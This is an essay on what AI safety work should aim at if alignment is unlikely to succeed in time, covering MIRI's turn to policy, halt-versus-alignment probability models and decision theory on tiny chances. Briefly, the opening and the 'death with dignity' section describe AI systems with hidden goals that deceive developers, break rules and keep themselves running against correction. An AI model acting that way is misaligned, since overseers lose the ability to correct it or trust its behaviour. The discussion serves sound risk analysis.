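# What AI safety work should do if alignment is unlikely to succeed in time

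## The question and the belief behind it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up the problem around 2003 under the name "Friendly AI", and the large AI companies now have alignment teams. Nobody yet has a method that researchers generally trust for systems smarter than people, and some researchers think it very unlikely that anyone will find one before such systems exist. If they are right, the usual argument for alignment research, that it will produce a method and developers will use it, is much weaker, and people who work on AI safety have to decide what, if anything, to do instead.

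The difficulty starts with training, in which developers adjust billions of a model's internal numbers, rather than writing rules for its behaviour, until its outputs score well on training examples and on ratings by people or other programs. A high score shows that the model behaves well in situations like those in training, but not why. A model with the intended goal can earn the same score as one with a different goal that calls for the same behaviour during training, and the two may behave differently once circumstances change. While a system is weaker than the people in charge of it, they can notice the fault and retrain the system or switch it off. They may not get the chance to correct a system that can out-plan them and keep itself running.

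Solving alignment "in time" means solving it well enough before someone builds an AI that people could not stop. The fastest builder sets that deadline, so a laboratory cannot postpone it by being careful. The same alignment progress could be enough if such an AI arrives in 2060 but not if it arrives in 2028. Solving alignment well enough does not require a finished theory if a cruder method works for the systems that people build.

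Demaree (2021), in *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, set out the pessimistic premise as a short argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, will probably come soon. Alignment research is nowhere near a solution and will not be near one by then, so the first AGI will be misaligned. Demaree saw two ways out, faster research and slower AI, and gave a rough estimate for the first. If the world spends $100 million a year on alignment and progress grows with the square root of spending, then raising spending to $2 billion a year would make research about 4.5 times faster, and five years would produce as much progress as 22 years at the current rate. Demaree offered the inputs as guesses and no longer endorses the piece. Even if the guesses are right, speeding up present research would help little if the obstacle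 is something other than time, such as the need for an idea that nobody has or developers who would ignore the answer.

### Three reasons for a low estimate

One reason for pessimism is that alignment may be too hard. In a strategy update reviewing 2023, MIRI said that humanity understands vastly less about how to align smarter-than-human systems than the task probably requires. It thought most of the field was either not working on the core difficulties or assuming them away. Someone who believes this should want either a radically different approach or for nobody to build such systems at all.

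Time may also be too short. Alignment might take thirty years to solve, but MIRI's researchers, polled in autumn 2023, gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. For someone with this worry, the remedy is to delay AGI or speed up alignment research.

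Institutions may also not act on what researchers know. *Pacing the Frontier* observes that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The remedies are law, international agreement, and safety methods that take so little time and money that a hurried developer will adopt them.

Many pessimists hold more than one of these beliefs. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) includes comments from people who work on long-term AI risk. One respondent, who put the risk from misaligned AI at 66%, gave three reasons: the builder might apply a solution badly or not at all, alignment might always reduce capability and so lose out to competition, or the problem might have no solution. Even a respondent who put the risk at 12% mentioned that the people who build AGI might not follow the research.

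The chance of alignment in time is the probability that the problem is soluble, times the probability that researchers then solve it before the deadline, times the probability that builders then use the solution. Someone who puts these at 50%, 20% and 20% gets 2%, despite thinking the problem is as likely to be soluble as not. Someone else could also get 2% by being nearly sure that the problem is insoluble, with no worries about time or institutions. Perfect institutions would raise the first person's estimate to 10% but leave the second person's unchanged, so the two would fund quite different work.

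### A low alignment chance is not yet a low chance of survival

People might also stop building. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, whether temporary or indefinite, and once it is a possibility the overall chance of a good outcome depends on three quantities:

- *a*, the alignment chance: the probability that researchers solve alignment in time if nobody halts AI development (a solution that builders ignore does not count);
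- *h*, the halt chance: the probability that the world halts the development of smarter-than-human AI before it is too late;
- *g*, the chance that a halt ends well: the probability of a good outcome given that a halt happens.

The overall chance of success, *p*, is then

*p = h·g + (1 − h)·a*

If *a* = 2%, *h* = 10% and *g* = 40%, the halt branch contributes 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percentage points. The branch without a halt contributes 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8 points. So *p* is 5.8%, and more than two thirds of it comes from the halt branch, even though the chance of a halt is only 10%. These inputs are illustrative, not anyone's forecast, and the table varies them.

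| Case | *a* | *h* | *g* | Points from a halt | Points from alignment without a halt | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Alignment chance doubled | 4% | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.6% |
| Halt chance doubled | 2% | 20% | 40% | 8.0 | 1.6 | 9.6% |
| Halt likely, and likely to end well | 2% | 60% | 80% | 48.0 | 0.8 | 48.8% |

The bottom row describes someone who has almost no hope for alignment under present conditions but still thinks a good outcome is about as likely as not. One extra percentage point of *a* adds 0.9 of a point to *p*, while one extra point of *h* adds *g − a*, which is 0.38. The middle rows show a larger gain from raising *h* because they double each value, which adds ten points to *h* but only two to *a*. Which work is better depends on how hard it is to gain each point, which the formula doesn't include. The formula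 does show that a halt helps only if *g* is larger than *a*.

MIRI gave no such figures, but it made a similar comparison. It called its new policy work very unlikely to save humanity, and every other plan it knew of even less likely to. In the terms above, *h·g* is small and *a* is smaller. The institute moved from alignment research towards arguing for a halt because of that ranking.

The formula omits futures in which nobody halts AI or solves alignment but things still go tolerably, perhaps because an AI with the wrong goals leaves people alone. Anyone who finds such futures plausible would need to add a term for them. The three quantities are also not independent in practice, since a frightening accident could raise *h* and change what people do with the time a halt gives them.

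### Who holds which estimate

Very low estimates date back to at least 2014, when the Financial Times paraphrased Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who later ran the institute, as giving a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, Soares for a time put humanity's chances in double digits. He lowered them again when the politics soured and some of the key people turned out to understand the problem less well than he had thought.

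The best-known MIRI numbers come from a survey that Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent in May 2021 to about 117 people at several organisations, 44 of whom replied. One question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, and the five respondents from MIRI answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. A future in which people live well but far below what was possible can count as a "yes", as one respondent complained, and the question does not set aside the possibility of a halt. The five answers are therefore not estimates of extinction, and subtracting them from 100% does not give *a*. Five answers from the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey are also a small sample of the institute.

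Bensinger's survey also asked how likely the same loss was to result from too little technical safety research, compared with a world that put a huge effort into it. The median answer was 20%. One person answered 20% to this and 90% to the question about misaligned systems, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another respondent, who put the chance that humans build AGI at 94%, answered about 2% to both questions.

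Machine-learning researchers were less pessimistic than the specialist groups. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports a 2022 survey in which they gave, on average, a 14% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes and a 24% chance to "extremely good" ones. The share who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

By September 2026 such estimates were in the general news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) reported that Hubinger also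 rated the risk from current models as low. Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic has "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Hubinger's figure is not directly comparable with MIRI's 66% to 98%, because his is a lower bound on the chance of extinction within ten years, while the MIRI answers cover any drastic loss of value at any time.

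Paul Christiano, a long-standing alignment researcher, gave no number but now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about how dangerous automated AI research would be, when it might come, and whether a runaway acceleration is possible. So the belief that alignment will probably fail is a serious minority position among people who know the subject.

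### What kind of numbers these are

All these figures are personal degrees of belief. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected to Hubinger's estimate because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold argued that an expert who gives a percentage therefore implies knowledge they do not have. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) made part of the same case from within computer science, arguing that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what happens when AI systems design better AI systems.

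The survey answers support the critics' point about precision. One of Bensinger's respondents admitted that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could shift the answers by tens of percentage points. A similar survey by another team asked about existential catastrophe from AI without restricting the cause. Its median was 10%, lower than Bensinger's medians of 20% and 30%, even though the broader question should have drawn higher answers. Some people may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction.

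Still, anyone who chooses between safety projects acts on some estimate of the chance that alignment will succeed in time, and leaving that estimate unstated does not make it better founded. Whether the chance is 2% or 4% matters very little here, but 2% and 50% call for different work.

Probability theory also provides a check that needs no data. A coherent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. They should therefore give at most a one-in-ten chance to their estimate ever rising tenfold. Someone who puts *a* at 2% but sees an even chance that next year's research will raise it to 20% is inconsistent, because that possibility alone implies a present estimate of at least 10%.

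### The premise at the end of 2026

The strongest recent evidence for the premise is how fast AI capabilities are improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion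 times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI may already be speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

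One argument against the premise is that benchmark horizons may overstate what models do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on AI use inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, the deadline may be later than the trend suggests, which weakens the argument from time but not the arguments from difficulty and institutions.

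Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. This weakness could slow AI research that depends on judgment, but it also weakens the hope that AI will solve alignment, because deciding whether a smarter system has the right goals looks much more like those tasks than like coding.

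Present models have a mixed alignment record. They mostly do what users ask, and even a researcher as worried about alignment as Hubinger rates their risk as low. But testers still catch them breaking rules, and good behaviour in a system that people can correct is limited evidence of how a system would behave if people couldn't correct it.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. But one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to agree on a slowdown could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

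People who accept the premise, or take it seriously enough to plan for it, have proposed different responses. The most modest is to keep raising the odds of success without expecting to succeed. Some would plan only for the cases in which success is still possible. Others favour high-variance bets, projects that will probably fail but have a small chance of a very good result. Many want governments to delay or halt AI development to give researchers more time. A few have considered a pivotal act, in which one group uses a limited AI to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. Another proposal is to adopt partial safety measures, which would lower the risk from AI somewhat without solving alignment. If control fails anyway, work done beforehand might make the failure less harmful.

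## How much work is worth when the chance of success is small

The value of safety work depends on how much it changes *p*, the overall chance of a good outcome. A treatment that raises a patient's chance of recovery from 5% to 15% does more good than one that raises it from 95% to 96%. Economists call the effect of one more unit of work its marginal effect. This can be large or small when *p* is low, so putting *p* at 1% is not enough to conclude that safety work is hardly worth doing.

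### What one more step adds

The value of extra work depends partly on *p*, the chance that alignment succeeds in time. Suppose alignment requires some unknown amount of progress, and researchers will make a certain amount before the deadline. A little extra work changes the outcome only if the requirement falls in the narrow range between the progress they would have made anyway and the progress they make with the extra work. Someone who puts *p* near 50% thinks the requirement could well be near that range, while someone who puts *p* at 1% thinks it is almost certainly far beyond it.

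The logistic success curve turns this into numbers. Let *L* be the log-odds of success, a scale on which each doubling of the odds is a step of the same size:

*L = ln(p/(1 − p))*, which rearranges to *p = 1/(1 + e^−L)*

Differentiating *p* with respect to *L* gives *e^−L/(1 + e^−L)²*, which equals *p(1 − p)*. For a small step *dL*, then,

*dp = p(1 − p)·dL*

A gain of 0.1 in *L* raises the odds by about a tenth. It adds about 2.5 percentage points to *p* when *p* is 50%, 0.9 of a point at 10%, and 0.1 of a point at 1%. The same research advance is therefore worth about 25 times as much to someone who puts *p* at 50% as to someone who puts it at 1%. When *p* is low, the gain is nearly proportional to *p*, so someone whose estimate of *p* falls to a tenth of what it was should value the work about a tenth as much.

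Pessimism lowers the value of work, but raising the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point still matters a lot when everyone's life is at stake. Multiplying eight billion lives by that increase gives eight million expected lives saved. Some pessimists have proposed maximising log-odds, and the curve's upward bend at low *p* gives them a reason to take risks, but neither idea is needed to show that work with a 1% chance of success can be worth doing.

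The curve is only an assumption about how progress turns into success. Suppose instead that alignment needs one idea that nobody has had yet, and that each independent attempt has the same small chance of finding it. If 20 attempts together have a 1% chance, each has about a 0.05% chance, and a twenty-first would add about 0.05 percentage points. If the 1% came from 2,000 attempts, one more would add a hundredth as much. In this case, the value of another attempt depends as much on how many people are already trying as on *p*.

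A commenter on MIRI's (2024) strategy update, which announced a shift to policy, guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. If the commenter is right, the failures so far are weak evidence that the problem is insoluble, and someone who starts from different assumptions could contribute more than the curve implies.

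### When the estimate is itself uncertain

Few people who say "1%" are sure of the model of the world behind it. They might give 90% credence to a view on which alignment is very hard and *p* is 1%, and 10% to a view on which it is merely difficult and *p* is 30%. Their overall probability is the average, 3.9%. To value a step of 0.1 in log-odds, they should work out what it adds under each view and then average:

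- the hopeless view contributes 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.09 of a point;
- the hopeful view contributes 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.1, or 0.21 of a point.

The total is 0.30 percentage points, three times the value for someone certain that the chance of success is 1%. About 70% of the total comes from the 10% probability given to the more hopeful estimate.

In this example, the total depends more on the credence in the hopeful view than on the hopeless view's *p*. Lowering that *p* from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total from 0.30 to 0.22 of a point, while lowering the credence in the hopeful view from 10% to 1% reduces it from 0.30 to 0.12. A pessimist who wants to know what their work is worth should therefore spend less time refining their estimate of *p* and more time asking how likely they are to be wrong about the difficulty of the problem.

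The calculation assumes that the same work moves the log-odds equally under both views, which is often false. Today's methods might need only steady improvement if the hopeful view is right, but if the hard view is right, they may be useless and only a new theory would help. The average is also lower than the 0.37 of a point that the formula gives for the overall 3.9%, because the curve's slope does not rise in proportion to *p*.

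### Alignment or a halt

In the starting case used earlier, doubling the halt chance *h* adds 3.8 points to *p*, and doubling the alignment chance *a* adds 1.8. Doubling *h* is therefore the better use of effort unless it takes more than about 2.1 times as much work as doubling *a*.

Nobody knows how much work either doubling would take. For a rough comparison, we can assume that equal effort raises the log-odds of each chance by the same amount, and see which increase adds most. The table does this for an increase of 0.1, still with *a* at 2% and *g* at 40%. It includes work on *g*, the chance that a halt ends well, which might mean planning what researchers would do with the extra time.

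| Halt chance *h* | Points added by a step in *a* | Points added by a step in *h* | Points added by a step in *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

For someone who thinks alignment has only a 2% chance of success, alignment work is still about five times as valuable as work on a halt if the chance of a halt is 1%. The two are about equally valuable if that chance is 5%, and above 5% work on a halt is more valuable. Two people who are equally pessimistic about alignment can therefore disagree completely about what to do because one puts the chance of a halt at 1% and the other at 10%, a difference that neither could easily defend with evidence.

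The assumption that each option takes equal effort is weak. A field that few people have tried may offer early gains for little effort, while a halt needs the agreement of governments, which a small group may be unable to persuade however hard it tries. The table is most useful for showing which disagreements matter.

### If one approach is 99% sure to fail

In April 2022, MIRI's leaders were publicly very pessimistic about alignment but still had more hope in it than in policy. In *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, Harth (2022) asked why they did not tell people to try something else. Harth imagined someone who is more than 99% confident that the approach they know best will fail, but still recommends that everybody keep working on it and ignore the alternatives. Harth argued that there must be some probability of success for alignment below which the alternatives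 are worth considering.

Harth named three approaches. Campaigners could persuade a large part of the AI field to work on safety. Philosophers could look for a simple specification of value that would be easier to give to an AI. Governments could cooperate to build many narrow systems instead of a general one. Harth said the differences between the caricature and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known researcher, weren't obvious, but was careful not to say that the caricature described him.

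The argument fails as a rule about percentages, because an approach with a 1% chance of success is still the best one available if the others have a 0.1% chance and take as much work to improve. One reader replied that MIRI had made this comparison and had given up on an AI ban or slowdown because governments could not even ban gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous and ought to be much easier to stop. Yudkowsky had told advocates of AI policy to get that research banned first, or else let "foolish optimists" learn from trying and failing.

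Harth questioned how much anyone could learn from the example. People worried about AI had put very little effort into banning gain-of-function research, so their failure to get a ban was weak evidence of what a serious campaign on AI could do. A defender answered that a gain-of-function ban is a simpler problem that shares much of the difficulty of an AI ban, and compared it to the simplified alignment problems MIRI studied before the full one. One of those was how an AI can trust a successor it designs. But MIRI published its work on that problem in 2013, and nobody had expected other alignment researchers to wait for the answer. A policy campaign that spent eight years on a practice case might finish too late.

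Harth's argument was stronger. MIRI's low estimate for policy came mostly from analogy, so people should be ready to revise it. The averaging above also applies to *h*. A person who is 90% sure that a halt has a 1% chance but gives 10% credence to a 30% chance should value work on a halt about four times as highly as someone certain of 1%. This uncertainty also makes small experiments more valuable, since their results could redirect much larger efforts.

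The other reply concerned comparative advantage, the idea that people should do what they are relatively best at. Harth accepted that this might justify MIRI continuing with alignment, but thought MIRI should then have told everyone else to do something different. In the table, with *h* at 10%, a step in *h* is worth about 1.9 times a step in *a*, so an alignment researcher should switch if they would be at least half as effective at policy. With *h* at 1%, they would have to be five times as effective at policy to justify switching.

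### How MIRI changed course

MIRI later made roughly the change that Harth had asked for. In 2017 it had begun a largely unpublished research programme to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the prevailing machine-learning methods. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Soares, then the institute's director, wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether it had failed because of their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. They changed course partly because of the deadline, since he thought people working too slowly to meet it would do better to drop a project and look for one with a real chance.

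MIRI's judgement was about marginal value, and it did not yet favour policy. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, more than in any other year from 2019 to 2024, then scaled back its research and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone" and could only hope, and prepare, for a surprise that his picture of the world did not allow for. MIRI had very little hope for a technical solution, but much more than for an international halt, because it thought the obstacles to a halt were so obvious.

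In 2023, some MIRI staff became less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, impressed them more than they had expected. The public also took warnings of extinction more seriously that year than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and a US Senate forum opened with a question about participants' probability of doom.

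In MIRI's view, *a* had fallen and *h* had risen, which reversed the ranking of these two small chances. Part of the evidence was that MIRI had started speaking to a general audience and the reception was better than it had expected. MIRI changed its priorities during 2023 and announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably come ahead of research.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in the same announcement. She thought MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium and long term was research, and wanted it to do technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies over the next one to three years than from hoping for substantial regulation.

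The change led MIRI to close its Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of idealised decision-makers, according to one of the team's members in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024). By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It expected to spend $5.6 million that year and did not know whether the donors who had funded its alignment work would also fund a public campaign.

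In 2025 the campaign centred on a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Staff also briefed policymakers and drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI (2025) expected its spending for the year to total about $7.1 million. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, with roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Most of the research was now on governance, though a small amount of technical alignment work continued.

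MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, including a matching grant, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported two more gifts early in the year, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

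In 2026 MIRI started a daily news and commentary service called AI StopWatch, had six governance papers accepted at a machine-learning workshop, and published an article in *The Hill* asking the US government to lead a global halt. That autumn, after Coxon resigned and the employees called for a possible slowdown, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun.

It is very hard to say whether all this has raised *h*, and by how much for each dollar. MIRI reports that members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive. But more capable models and companies' own warnings would have changed those conversations anyway. Outsiders also lack a full account of the costs. A critic commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked what MIRI's undisclosed projects had been and what they had cost. An employee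 replied that MIRI publishes some lists of its outputs and budget, but no exhaustive ones.

### How small a chance still counts

Suppose a year of MIRI's work, at $8 million, raised *h* by one hundredth of a percentage point. With *g* at 40% and *a* at 2%, this would add 0.0038 of a percentage point to *p*, which is a chance of about one in 26,000 of changing the outcome for humanity. A donor who gave $1,000 of the $8 million would account for a chance of about one in 200 million. These figures are invented, but a person or an organisation can realistically hope for chances of this size, and some philosophers doubt that chances this small can oblige anyone to act.

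The doubt arises from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A large enough prize can make up for any chance of success, however small. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a dialogue that takes its name from an earlier post by Yudkowsky, shows where this can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet.

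Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the case more like preventing extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a deadly plague, and that buying the stranger a pint will keep a vaccine factory running. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real, and the rest of the story a one in a million chance if it is, for a combined chance of one in a quadrillion. But if humanity survives, about ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Worse, every choice of shop or road has some tiny effect on the chance of extinction, and these effects would come to dominate all his decisions.

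*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. But it is hard to decide which possibilities count as small. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between minus one and some enormous limit. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result is improbable enough to ignore. Similarly, a 1% chance of solving alignment could consist of a thousand research ideas with a one in 100,000 chance each, and someone who discarded each idea as too unlikely would discard the whole 1%.

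More careful versions of the rule also have problems. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small chances either still leads a person to accept some gambles like the mugger's or gives them circular preferences, in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason to ignore some tiny probabilities. It argues that the available evidence is often too coarse to distinguish them from zero. This reason applies to the mugger's claim to have magic, and to some claims about safety work, when nobody can tell whether a project's chance of success is one in a million or one in a trillion.

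Other philosophers accept the gambles. They endorse "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good is better than a modest good for certain. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* opens with a donor who can either save one life for sure or pay for speculative physics research with a minute chance of making vast numbers of happy lives possible. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that a donor who rejects the research has to accept stranger things, such as turning down trade-offs that look obviously good and letting their choice depend on events it cannot affect, like what happened in ancient Egypt.

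*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows why every position here is uncomfortable. Someone with a certain benefit is offered a 99% chance of one a thousand times larger, then a series of further trades that each multiply the chance by 0.99 and the benefit by a thousand. Each trade looks good, but after about 1,400 of them the chance is below one in a million. Accepting them all means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a sure benefit, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Stopping at some point means giving up an enormous gain to avoid a very slight loss of probability, which they call timidity. The remaining option is to deny that a person who prefers B to A and C to B must prefer C to A.

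Recklessness also has no natural limit. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett points out that on the fanatical view any chance of infinite value, however small, outweighs every finite good. A consistent fanatic would therefore have little reason to work on AI safety, except where it affected the chance of infinite value.

A 1% chance of saving humanity is well above the range in this dispute about very small probabilities. People buy insurance and accept unpleasant medical treatment because of chances that size, and Pruss assumes that any threshold for "very small" is below one in a hundred. Raising *p* by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the people alive now, so the case for acting doesn't depend on counting quadrillions of future people.

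### One person's share

An individual's contribution is far smaller. If 10,000 people together raised *p* by one percentage point, each would add one in a million on average. That is still a billion times the chance in Balfour's pub example. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work of this kind to voting, which people seldom regard as a mugging even though one vote almost never decides an election.

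Seatbelts are another common comparison, because the chance that one will save a life on any single trip is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing one is not fanatical but denies that this justifies any sacrifice whatever for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Drivers wear seatbelts on every trip, and the risk this reduces is not tiny over a lifetime. A career in AI safety happens once, so the small chances accumulate across people instead of over one person's repeated choices. If all 10,000 people ignored their share because it was too small, they would lose the whole percentage point.

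Some people will still object that their own work would almost certainly achieve nothing. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and three co-authors argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024) that wanting to make a difference oneself can conflict with wanting the world to go better. Suppose that if nobody acts, a coin toss will save ten people on heads and nobody on tails. An intervention would instead save nobody on heads and 11 people on tails. It improves the world's prospects from an even chance of saving ten people to an even chance of saving 11. But the person who intervenes also has an even chance of causing ten deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Somebody who is cautious about their own impact will therefore refuse to intervene, which is a mistake if they care about the people at risk.

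The same reasoning applies when each of the 10,000 can either save one life for certain or add a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people. If all of them choose the certain option, they save 10,000 lives. If all choose the long shot, they save 80 million in expectation, but there is a 99% chance that their work changes nothing. Preferring the certain option is understandable, but it reflects concern for the helper's own record more than for the people who need help.

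The more serious doubt is whether an individual's contribution is positive. Work on AI safety can backfire by speeding up AI, giving developers false confidence, or drawing talented people away from something better. If a project has a 55% chance of raising *p* by one in a million and a 45% chance of lowering it by the same amount, its expected benefit is one in ten million, and a slight change in those percentages would make it harmful in expectation. This can happen to people with good intentions. Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral.

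## The "death with dignity" proposal

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, that MIRI had a new strategy called "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people who cared about the problem should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds of survival adds one "bit" of dignity, whether the odds start at one in a hundred or one in a million.

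The date left many readers unsure how much of this he meant. Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, responded in a comment approved by Yudkowsky and Soares. He wrote that, as far as he knew, only the title and the last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because pessimism is not a strategy, and the last answer lets worried readers believe that the whole post is an April Fool's prank. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, although "0%" was a loose way of saying "very low". He added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and would become more hopeful if the situation improved. One reader replied that joking about which parts were jokes was bound to confuse people.

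### Why change the goal

If humanity's chance of survival is 0.01%, a project that doubles it has done very well, but everyone is still almost certain to die. People who see their work this way often stop doing it, even though they still want to survive. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three possible responses. People can change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them, which few manage. They can persuade themselves that some plan will probably work. Or they can change their goal from survival to raising the log-odds of survival, as Yudkowsky proposed.

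Adopting a new goal can lead to bad decisions, but talking oneself into expecting success is probably worse. Beliefs support one another, so someone who does this will also start making poor predictions about AI. In his post, Yudkowsky warns at length against acting as if the world were more convenient than it is.

Yudkowsky's main example was research into what goes on inside AI models. He imagined researchers warning a company's managers that its newest system might be planning to deceive them. The managers carry on because the warning is uncertain and competitors are close behind. The research saves nobody in this scenario, but Yudkowsky thought this a more dignified end than one in which nobody had tried to produce a warning. The research could also help if he was wrong about the problem in a way that made it easier, because people who already had tools for detecting deception would be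 better placed to benefit.

### Log-odds as an objective

A goal chosen to keep people motivated might still recommend the wrong work. This can't happen when each option has a single known chance of success, because log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so both measures put the options in the same order. But they can disagree about gambles. One commenter compared a sure 0.5% chance of survival with an even lottery between 0.1% and 1%. The lottery gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. Its average log-odds are

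*½ ln(0.001/0.999) + ½ ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −5.75*

which corresponds to a chance of about 0.32%. Someone who maximises average log-odds would therefore refuse the lottery and keep the 0.5%.

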